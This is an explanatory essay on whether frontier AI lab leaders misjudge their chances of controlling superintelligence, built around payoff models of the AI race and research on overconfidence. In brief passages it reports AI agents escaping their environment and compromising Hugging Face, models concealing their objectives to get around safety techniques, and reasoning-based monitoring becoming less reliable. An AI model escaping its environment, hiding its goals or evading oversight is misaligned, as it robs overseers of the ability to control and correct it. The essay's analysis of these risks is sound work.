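# Do frontier AI developers misjudge their own odds of controlling and benefiting from superintelligence?

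## The decision to race, and what it would mean to misjudge it

A few companies, usually called frontier developers or labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of their leaders have said for years that such an AI could escape human control. The companies are also racing to build it, each developing more capable AI as fast as it can to avoid falling behind the others. Whether that is a sensible gamble, even from the leaders' own point of view, depends on a few estimates they have to make themselves.

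### The people who decide

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the choice rests largely with the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the nonprofit foundation and the for-profit arm had almost identical boards after the 2025 restructuring, and their members mostly defer to Altman. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a more elaborate arrangement. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering, the seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the board.

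In August 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis became its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Meta hired Alexandr Wang in 2025 to lead its Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman (Rediff, 2025). xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Treating each developer as one leader with one set of beliefs is simpler but somewhat less realistic.

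Leaders of frontier AI labs have long warned about the technology they are building. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (TIME, *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*). OpenAI later declared that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it. That warning prompted MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race* to ask why development continues at all. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei were both publicly arguing for a slower pace while competing as hard as before. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* presents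 this as the lab leaders' central dilemma.

The fact that many groups of clever people are racing to build AI does not show that racing is each group's best selfish move. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates this with a room of chess champions playing furiously at an event where every prize goes to the best checkers player. They are certainly playing chess, but it is a bad strategy. Grace also compares the AI race to a set of cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

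### Alignment, loss of control and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, and by September 2026 its leaders were openly talking about AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. This is difficult because developers don't write those aims into the system line by line. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that they repeat a simple optimisation step on a vast amount of computing power and then have to study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. He considers generalisation the hard part because a model that acts well in the situations its training covered can act differently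 in new ones, and smarter models meet more new ones. Pachocki also separates goal alignment (whether the AI tries to do its task) from value alignment (whether it holds to sound principles when instructions conflict or when it believes nobody is watching). He is referring to value alignment when he speaks of the long-term importance of alignment.

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against their developers' intent and nobody can stop or correct them any longer. In mid-2026 OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a failure of alignment, but not a loss of control, because OpenAI could still pause its training afterwards. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an AI would need to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access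 to real-world systems and resisting shutdown to cause a loss of control.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI systems can design and build their more capable successors. A developer whose AI speeds up its research might turn a small lead into a large one, which makes being first look more valuable. But people may no longer be involved in that research, and Anthropic grants in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. Pachocki expects progress to continue into self-improvement and doubts that speeding it up is the right collective choice, but he directs OpenAI's research towards it because he sees that as the only way to stay at the frontier.

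### The decision as a sum

Suppose the leader of an AI company must choose between racing to build superintelligence and abstaining, which leaves the race to others. There are three possible outcomes: the leader's company gets there first and keeps control, a rival gets there first and keeps control, or whoever gets there first loses control. Losing control is assigned a value of 0, no matter whose AI it was. Six quantities then describe the choice.

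| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| w | chance that the leader's company is first, if it races |
| c | chance that the company keeps control, if it is first |
| r | chance that a rival keeps control, if the rival is first |
| V | value to the leader of winning with control |
| R | value to the leader of a rival's winning with control |
| d | amount by which abstaining raises r |

Racing is worth

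wcV + (1 − w)rR

The first term covers the futures in which the company wins, and the second covers those in which it races and loses to a rival. If the leader abstains, a rival is certain to be first, and the value is

(r + d)R

Anthropic has said of this branch that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as Olson and Schechner reported in *The Wall Street Journal*. The term d is included because a rival with one fewer competitor may take more care. It could be zero if the remaining companies would go on exactly as before, or negative if the company that left was the one whose safety research the others borrowed.

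To compare the two, subtract rR from both. Racing keeps w(cV − rR) and abstaining keeps dR, so racing pays when

w(cV − rR) > dR

The left-hand side is the gain from winning oneself rather than having a rival win, multiplied by the chance of bringing that about. The right-hand side is the care that rivals give up because one more company is chasing them. When d is 0, the right-hand side is zero and the rule simplifies to cV > rR, so the chance of being first no longer matters as long as it is above zero. A company with a 2% chance of winning then has the same reason to race as the favourite, though it has less to gain. The familiar defence that "someone else will build it anyway" amounts to claiming that d is 0 or close to it.

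The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Let V be 100 and R be 90, so that the leader would rather win but expects most of the good, such as new medicines, to arrive whoever wins. Let w be 0.25, as in a field of four evenly matched companies, and let d be 0.05. The example compares two sets of beliefs the leader might hold about control.

| Beliefs about control | Racing | Abstaining | Coordinated slowdown |
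| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 0.8, r = 0.6 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 56 |
| c = 0.5, r = 0.5 | 46.25 | 49.5 | 56 |

In the first row, racing yields 60.5 (0.25 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.75 × 0.6 × 90) and abstaining yields 58.5 (0.65 × 90), so the leader races for a gain of two points. In the second row, the leader's ambitions and chance of winning are the same, but abstaining yields more than racing.

The last column adds a coordinated slowdown, an agreement among developers or governments to limit the pace of frontier development, and sets its value at 56. A leader with the first set of beliefs would still race, while a leader with the second would accept the slowdown because it beats racing by almost ten points. The 56 must already account for the slowdown's drawbacks. A slowdown that had none and improved anybody's odds of control would beat racing under either set of beliefs, so a leader who rejects one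 must be counting the losses from delay or the chance that others cheat. Cheating is a serious worry, since Anthropic itself concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. No company can choose a coordinated slowdown alone, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, gives the competing incentives within the industry as a reason one may never come.

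### "We are safer than they are"

The first leader races and the second abstains because of the gap between c and r, the belief that "we are safer than they are", rather than general optimism or gloom about AI. A leader who is very optimistic about everybody, with c and r both at 0.8, should abstain, because racing is worth 74 and abstaining 76.5. A leader who is gloomy about everybody but thinks a little better of its own side, with c at 0.4 and r at 0.2, should race, because racing is worth 23.5 and abstaining 22.5.

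With these values the gap has to be fairly wide. If rivals have a 60% chance of keeping control, the company needs a chance above 72% for racing to be worthwhile. The other quantities matter mainly because they affect how wide the gap must be. A leader with the first set of beliefs should race if the chance of winning is above about 17%, whereas a leader who gives every company a 50% chance of keeping control would need a chance of winning above 90%. If d falls to 0, the company needs just over a 54% chance of keeping control against a rival at 60%. Because V is larger than R, a leader could then knowingly run the less safe company and still gain by racing.

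The gloomy leader thinks that superintelligence will probably end in a loss of control whoever builds it, values an agreement to slow down at 56 against 23.5 for racing, and races anyway while no agreement exists. Such a leader could warn the public, plead for coordination and keep building, all in good faith, so this behaviour doesn't prove confusion, however odd it looks from outside. It does require the leader to believe in the gap between c and r. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's founders tell prospective shareholders they started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. If building frontier AI is the means to that end, the case for it depends heavily on Anthropic's c being higher than other people's r.

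A leader can also reach the same decision by setting R very low. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of China in September 2026. Taken literally, that sets R at about 0, which makes racing worthwhile given any chance of control, however slim. An R that low can justify almost anything, so there is good reason to examine the estimate.

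The model is crude. It assumes that the outcome depends entirely on who finishes first, and it leaves out both what a company earns along the way and the chance that racing brings superintelligence sooner for everyone. It also counts only what an outcome is worth to the developer or its leaders. The rest of the world, which did not choose the gamble, may value the same outcomes quite differently.

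### What counts as misjudgment

A leader misjudges the odds when they believe something that the evidence available to them at the time did not support. Their estimate can be too high or too low, and the error may not change the decision. Suppose a leader believed c was 0.8, with r at 0.6. If the evidence supported a c of 0.75, racing was still the better choice, but if it supported 0.65, the mistake changed the decision.

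On this definition, the outcome alone does not prove or rule out a misjudgment. A leader who has good grounds for putting the chance of control at 80% still has a one in five chance of losing control, while someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still misjudged the risk.

Selfishness is a separate failing, which affects V and R (what a leader wants) rather than w, c, r and d (what a leader believes). Suppose a leader cares so much about personally winning that they value a rival's success at only 10, against 100 for their own, and that each company has a 50% chance of keeping control. Racing is then worth 16.25 and abstaining 5.5. The leader may have made no factual error. The public would have good reason to object to the leader's priorities, but better information about control would not change the choice much.

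A leader's wants and beliefs are harder to separate than this suggests, because V, the value of winning, includes a forecast of how much of the benefit the winner would keep. Even a perfectly selfish leader can get that forecast wrong.

Leaders may also be insincere, saying things they don't believe. Some critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by hinting that they are terrifyingly good. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) traces this charge back well before the company's plans to go public. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, many took it for a calculated scare and many others for a public-relations blunder, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The New York legislator Alex Bores suspects technology companies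 of saying one thing about regulation and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. Such lobbying is some evidence about how much a company wants to be restrained. It is weak evidence about c, since a leader who sincerely feared losing control might still oppose an audit law because it was costly, was badly drafted, or bound one company and not its competitors.

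If the leaders' warnings are insincere, they would privately think control likely, and the question becomes whether that confidence is justified. Insincere warnings would hide what the leaders believe, but would not affect whether the belief is accurate.

### Scoring a belief about something that happens once

The usual way to test someone's probability estimates is to check their calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of many days, it rains on about 70% of them. The test requires many cases, and the arrival of superintelligence, if it happens, will provide only one.

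A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was well judged. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Suppose one forecaster had said 10% and another 25%, giving survival a 90% and a 75% chance. If humanity survived, an observer who began evenly split between them should favour the first by only about 55 to 45. A third forecaster who had said 0% on no grounds would score better than either. If humanity did not survive, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has offered a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

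The beliefs in the formula are even harder to check, because most of them concern scenarios that will never happen. Only one company can be first. If it is OpenAI, we would learn something about OpenAI's ability to keep control, but nothing direct about how well Anthropic would have done in its place. So even in hindsight, we won't be able to observe the gap between c and r, which the decision depends on, and we won't see the effect of abstaining unless a developer abstains.

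Publicly stated odds of catastrophe, often called p(doom), do not reveal the gap either. A leader with c at 0.8, r at 0.6 and a one-in-four chance of winning should expect a loss of control 35% of the time if they race. So should a leader with both c and r at 0.65. The two could state the same p(doom), yet with the values used above, the first ought to race and the second ought to abstain, by 63 to about 60. Heads of labs are often asked for their p(doom), but for this purpose it would be more useful to ask how much likelier their own company is than its nearest rival to keep control, and why.

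The remaining evidence is indirect. Developers also make forecasts that can be checked, about how fast models will improve and whether safeguards will hold, and a poor record on those should lower trust in their estimates of c. Researchers have also measured how much founders and executives tend to overrate their performance, their rank among others and the precision of their knowledge, which gives a starting point for judging the people who run AI companies.

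Some beliefs can be shown to be wrong without any event to test them. If the heads of two labs each believe that their own company has an 80% chance of keeping control and the other has a 60% chance, at least one of them is wrong, though each may be reasoning honestly from an inside view of their own company and an outside view of the other. One person's estimates can also be in tension. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told TIME it was odd to think that AI will be brilliant enough to find solutions no human thought of, yet not brilliant enough to slip past the controls humans think of. Expecting AI to be that brilliant raises a leader's estimate of V, and it should also lower their estimate of c. Both beliefs could be true if a developer used capable AI to build better controls, but a leader who relies on that should explain how it would work.

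Words and actions are stronger evidence of what a developer believes when they carry consequences. Before the share sale, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that the company would soon have to describe the danger to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, where misleading investors carries legal liability. The prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But liability also gives companies a reason to list every conceivable hazard, and they can say what AI "could" do without committing to a probability. Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

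Another passage in the same prospectus is more informative about c. Nolan reports that in it Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Pachocki concedes a similar problem at OpenAI, where researchers rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The company's own evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable. Any well-founded estimate of c has to rest on measurements like these. If they are getting worse as the models get stronger, a leader may still believe that c is 0.8, but would need other evidence to be sure of that figure, and surer of it than of a rival's chances.

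## When racing is rational even for someone with accurate beliefs

Several economists have modelled developers who know the odds and want to survive, but still race to build something that might kill them because stopping alone would leave them worse off. Racing therefore does not by itself prove that a developer has misjudged the odds. Other researchers start from similar assumptions and conclude that self-interest favours restraint. Much of the disagreement is about how the danger changes when one party stops.

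### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while investing in safety makes AGI, once reached, less likely to end in catastrophe ("doom"). They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that doom hits every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

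An example with invented numbers shows how much that last assumption matters. Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, a rival's safe win is worth 0, doom is worth −20, and a world without AGI is worth 0. If AGI carries a 40% risk of doom whoever builds it, building it has an expected value of −2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), so a firm with no rivals would not build it. If a firm with one equally strong rival drops out, the rival builds AGI and the firm's expected value is −8 (0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 20). If the firm stays in, it has an even chance of −2 or −8, which averages −5. Racing is therefore its better option, even though it judges the odds correctly and would prefer that nobody built AGI.

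Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Firms race at a negative expected value "because other firms are racing", and since a catastrophe would reach them anyway, they may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the winner until the number of firms passes a critical level, beyond which firms have shifted so much effort from safety to speed that the value is negative, but they still race. This level also matters for policy, because giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses there. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms.

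Like the gloomy leader described earlier, a firm in this position can in good faith both warn about doom and keep building. It can also sincerely ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules because they would relieve the pressure to skimp on safety.

The finding about the number of firms is less secure. A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analysed a different contest, in which players choose how much of an unsafe activity to engage in and everyone's survival is at stake if the activity passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make the players less reckless. Two reasonable models, both of which Polborn worked on, thus give opposite results, so neither can settle whether a fifth frontier lab makes the other four more dangerous.

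The trap depends on one firm's exit doing little to reduce the risk. In the example, dropping out would beat racing if the rival, with nobody chasing it, took enough care to bring the risk of doom below 25%. This risk is the quantity d in the payoff formula. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes what happens when the prospect of shared ruin does not deter players from moving first. It identifies a "suicide region", where the value of AGI is high enough to make players race but too low to make up for the expected loss from ruin. The region grows as ruin gets worse, because AGI must then be worth more to justify the risk, but players are no less willing to race. By contrast, *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls only on the developer that ignored safety. This gives developers a selfish reason to be careful, which they lack when the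 danger is shared.

### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

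Suppose two teams have an enmity, e, of 1, and each knows how capable both are. The team that is behind has nothing to lose, so it cuts its safety to 0. The leader can then set its safety as high as its lead, but no higher, and still win. If it is 0.2 ahead, it sets its safety at 0.2 and wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. With less enmity, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, so halving e to 0.5 doubles its safety to 0.4. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team could do better by changing its own choice alone.

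With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When e is 1, the average chance of avoiding disaster falls from 33% with two teams to 17% with five.

Knowing more can also make the race more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. If no team knows any capability, not even its own, two teams will each choose a safety of 0.5, and five will each choose 0.2, because no team can tell that it is behind and has to gamble. Once the teams know one another's capabilities and their own, these figures drop to the 33% and 17% above. This result does not hold in every model. *Information in risky technology races*, a later modelling paper, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help at the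 early, uncertain stages of development, but cautions against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

No team in this model can decline to build, and somebody always wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that assigning every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster assumes they all suffer equally. The model therefore explains how competent people might build dangerous AI once they have all decided to build it. It doesn't address whether they should have decided to build it, which would require a different kind of game.

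### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who defend racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The main alternative is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter acting alone can catch only a rabbit, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other will and the rabbit if not.

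*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple model that can produce either game. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. If the builder loses control, both get a much worse payoff, D. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

The tables below use a W of 10 and a D of −90. Each cell gives the payoff to side A and then the payoff to side B. Here the chance of losing control is 5%:

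| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A prefers 5 to 0, and if B races, A prefers −4.5 to −14. Both end up at −4.5 when they could have had 0. In the next table the chance of losing control is 20%, and nothing else has changed:

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
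| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B races, A still prefers to race, since −18 is better than −26. But if B pauses, A now prefers to pause too, since 0 is better than −10. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side ranks racing alone first, then mutual restraint, then a mutual race, and pausing alone last. A stag hunt swaps the top two, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium that neither side wants to leave.

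One game turns into the other when racing alone is worth exactly 0, which happens when the chance of losing control equals W / (W + |D|). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the tables, the cut-off is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement should be possible by the lab heads' own estimates.

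That conclusion is right, but an equilibrium can exist and still be very hard to reach. In the 20% table, A should pause only if it is at least 44% sure that B will. At an 11% chance of losing control, just past the cut-off, A would have to be 90% sure. The post is also right that making defeat worse never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but greater fear of losing to B does mean A needs more trust in B before pausing. If A loses 30 instead of 10 when B wins, the 44% in the 20% table rises to 62%.

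### The case for selfish restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states are in a stag hunt, where a state that trusted its rival not to race would choose not to race either. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions give a state three reasons to fear winning. A rival that believes the state is about to gain such an advantage has good reason to attack its data centres first. An AI that can overpower a superpower's military could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. And whoever commands the AI could overrule the courts and legislatures at home.

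They do not quite establish this conclusion from their premises. They deliberately take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and hold that any "non-negligible" probability of the three dangers is enough to make both states prefer restraint. But a 5% danger is hardly negligible, and it produced a prisoner's dilemma in the table above. To show that both states would prefer restraint, they need to estimate the combined danger and show that it is above a cut-off.

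Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is sensible. In it, the US believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. If the US considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it should build. They propose verification as a way to avoid the race. They expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide, because of the data centres it needs, and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Inspection need not be perfect, since the trust each side requires falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a mutual race. These claims are about states, which have satellites and spies. A company has fewer ways to look inside a competitor and is unlikely to face a military attack.

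*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supplies the estimates that *The Manhattan Trap* leaves out. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no such risk, but it slows a state down, making it more likely to lose to a state that races. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence on the same scale.

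If the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the model's formulas imply that both states race when C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where a mutual pause is stable but neither state should pause if the other races. Above about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. If the states are unequal and one would win 88% of the time when both play alike, the stronger state should pause unilaterally once C is above about 1.4, but the weaker one will keep racing against it until C reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

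Extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but that doesn't settle whether racing is rational, because the 1.6 depends on a very generous assumption about a pause: when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. Each state therefore gives up very little by pausing. If a mutual pause were worth 0 instead, the same equations would put the cut-off at 5.7, the same figure the LessWrong post's formula gives for a 15% risk. The model also has only two players, who each choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

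In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a higher C makes a pause more attractive, while in *Strategic Preemption* it only makes the suicide region bigger. The models differ in whether holding back reduces the danger. In the first, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, the world is safe. The players in *Strategic Preemption* face the same ruin whether or not they pause, so they gain nothing by pausing, however terrible the ruin is.

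*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives another way in which holding back might help. In its model, doing only safety work is the best selfish choice even under assumptions that seem to clearly favor racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in something mediocre, the opponent puts all its effort into capabilities, and switching fully to safety work cuts one's own chance of being first from 50% to 0. Safety work is still the better choice because half of it carries over to the opponent, and making the likely winner much safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely oneself.

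The argument depends on the carry-over, because a developer whose safety research nobody else uses would give up its chance of winning for nothing. Grace herself says these models probably aren't very good, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether to speed up or slow down. That claim seems right. Her 2023 essay in TIME lists what the answer depends on, including how much safety a slower pace adds and how others respond. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because Bob might sprint anyway and they expect to be more careful than he would be.

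*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose from moment to moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, steady pacing cannot last. At middling levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels racing no longer is. Pacing requires no concern for the public, because each firm holds back to protect its own future profits. Faster safety research and more patient firms also make pacing easier.

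Pacing is most vulnerable to secrecy, because it works only when a firm expects its rival to notice and respond if it breaks away. If firms can hide what their models do until they deploy them, a firm that breaks away can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This is a practical concern because frontier labs do keep unreleased models.

### What an ageing founder might accept

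So far, every player has valued survival in roughly the same way. The people who run AI companies also have personal stakes, including their own mortality. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary ageing, which a superintelligence might cure. He counts only the interests of people alive today and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

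Building superintelligence can increase a person's expected years of life even if they correctly believe it is likely to kill them. Someone who expects to live another 20 years without superintelligence, and 200 years if it arrives and goes well, gains expected years from building it at any risk of death below 90%. For someone with 50 years left, the limit is 75%.

These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, which is seldom the real choice. Someone who waits a year might die during that year, but would benefit from any progress on safety in the meantime. Suppose the current risk of catastrophe is 20%. Someone with a 5% chance of dying this year should wait only if the delay cuts the risk by more than about four percentage points. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, when a man's chance of dying in a year is roughly 0.3%, so for them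 a cut of a quarter of a point would be enough. Wanting to live for centuries is therefore a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban but a weak reason to oppose a short delay. Bostrom's view is compatible with this, since in many versions of his model it is best to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly.

Money is a much weaker reason to take the risk. In the economist Charles Jones's 2024 analysis of growth under existential risk, which *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) partly follows, the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In a simplified, one-off version of the trade-off, AI will either multiply a person's consumption or kill them. Suppose that a year of life at today's living standard is worth five times that year's consumption, with each dollar valued at what one more dollar is worth to them now. The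 parameter γ measures how quickly consumption loses its value. At ten times today's consumption, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much as it is now when γ is 1, a hundredth when it is 2 and a thousandth when it is 3. The table gives the highest risk of death the person should accept.

| γ | Consumption × 10 | Consumption × 100 | Unlimited consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32% | 48% | any risk short of certain death |
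| 2 | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

When γ is above 1, the benefit of getting richer has a ceiling, and so does the risk worth taking for it. The heads of AI companies are already close to that ceiling. With γ at 2, someone who consumes a thousand times as much as the person in the table should accept a risk of no more than about 0.02%, even for unlimited wealth. Extra years of life don't have the same limit, since a rich person loses as many years by dying as a poor one does. A wealthy founder who knowingly accepts a 10% risk therefore probably wants something other than consumption, such as a longer life, a place in history or a future shaped by their own values, and one who accepts it for the money has very likely made a mistake.

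### Telling a trap from a mistake

The speed of the race doesn't show whether developers are misjudging their odds or racing rationally with accurate beliefs. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh compare two rational firms that see immediately when the other stops with an imaginary firm that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop. The imaginary firm always overestimates the profit from going a little further. The rational firms never go further than it does, but they may go just as far. If rational firms learn of a rival's stop after a long enough delay, they may never stop.

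A developer's response to its rivals slowing down is more revealing. At Davos in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both answers are what a leader who races only because its rivals do would give, but they commit neither developer to anything. A better test would be a concrete offer of a slowdown that every developer could verify. A developer that races only because of its rivals should accept the offer and be willing to pay for the inspections. Refusing would not prove a mistake, since a developer with well-founded confidence in its own controls might also refuse. But a developer that refused could no longer blame its rivals for the race, and the case for its racing would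 depend on whether its confidence was justified.

How a developer uses a lead also helps show whether competition explains its risk-taking. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team uses its whole lead to increase safety when enmity is at its highest, and gains even more safety from the same lead when enmity is lower. If a company pulled well ahead and took no more care than before, its behavior would be hard to explain by competition, unless it did not know it was ahead.

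In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer races whatever it believes about its rival, so correcting that belief changes nothing. In a stag hunt, a developer races only if it thinks its rival is likely to, so mistaken beliefs can trap both in a race that neither wants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American developer that races because it is sure China is racing may cause China to start. Inspections would help to tell the two games apart. If two developers could inspect each other's training runs and both then slowed down without any threat of punishment, they had been in a stag hunt, and each had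 been wrong about the other.

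## What research on overconfidence finds about founders and executives

A developer that races because it has misjudged its odds has probably overestimated its own controls, its standing against rivals or the reliability of its knowledge. Psychologists and economists have measured all of these errors, though mostly in students, small-business owners and finance executives rather than in people who run AI companies. They have found that the same person can overestimate one of these things and underestimate another.

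### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking one's performance, control or chance of success is better than it is. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high among others. Overprecision means being too sure one's beliefs are accurate. A student who thinks she got five quiz answers right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she also believes she got the top score when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself.

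In the payoff formula, overestimation raises a company's estimate of c, its chance of keeping control if it is first. Overplacement raises its estimate of w, its chance of being first, and widens the gap it sees between c and r, a rival's chance of keeping control. Racing is worthwhile only if that gap is wide enough, so overplacement is the error most likely to draw a leader into a race.

Overprecision affects the decision less directly. Suppose c is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, with the other values as in the earlier example (V at 100, R at 90, w at 0.25, r at 0.6 and d at 0.05). Racing is worth 60.5 on average, the same as if c were known to be 0.8. But a leader who could find out the true c first, and race only if it was 1, would average 62. A leader who feels certain that c is 0.8 sees no reason to fund a test of c or wait for its results.

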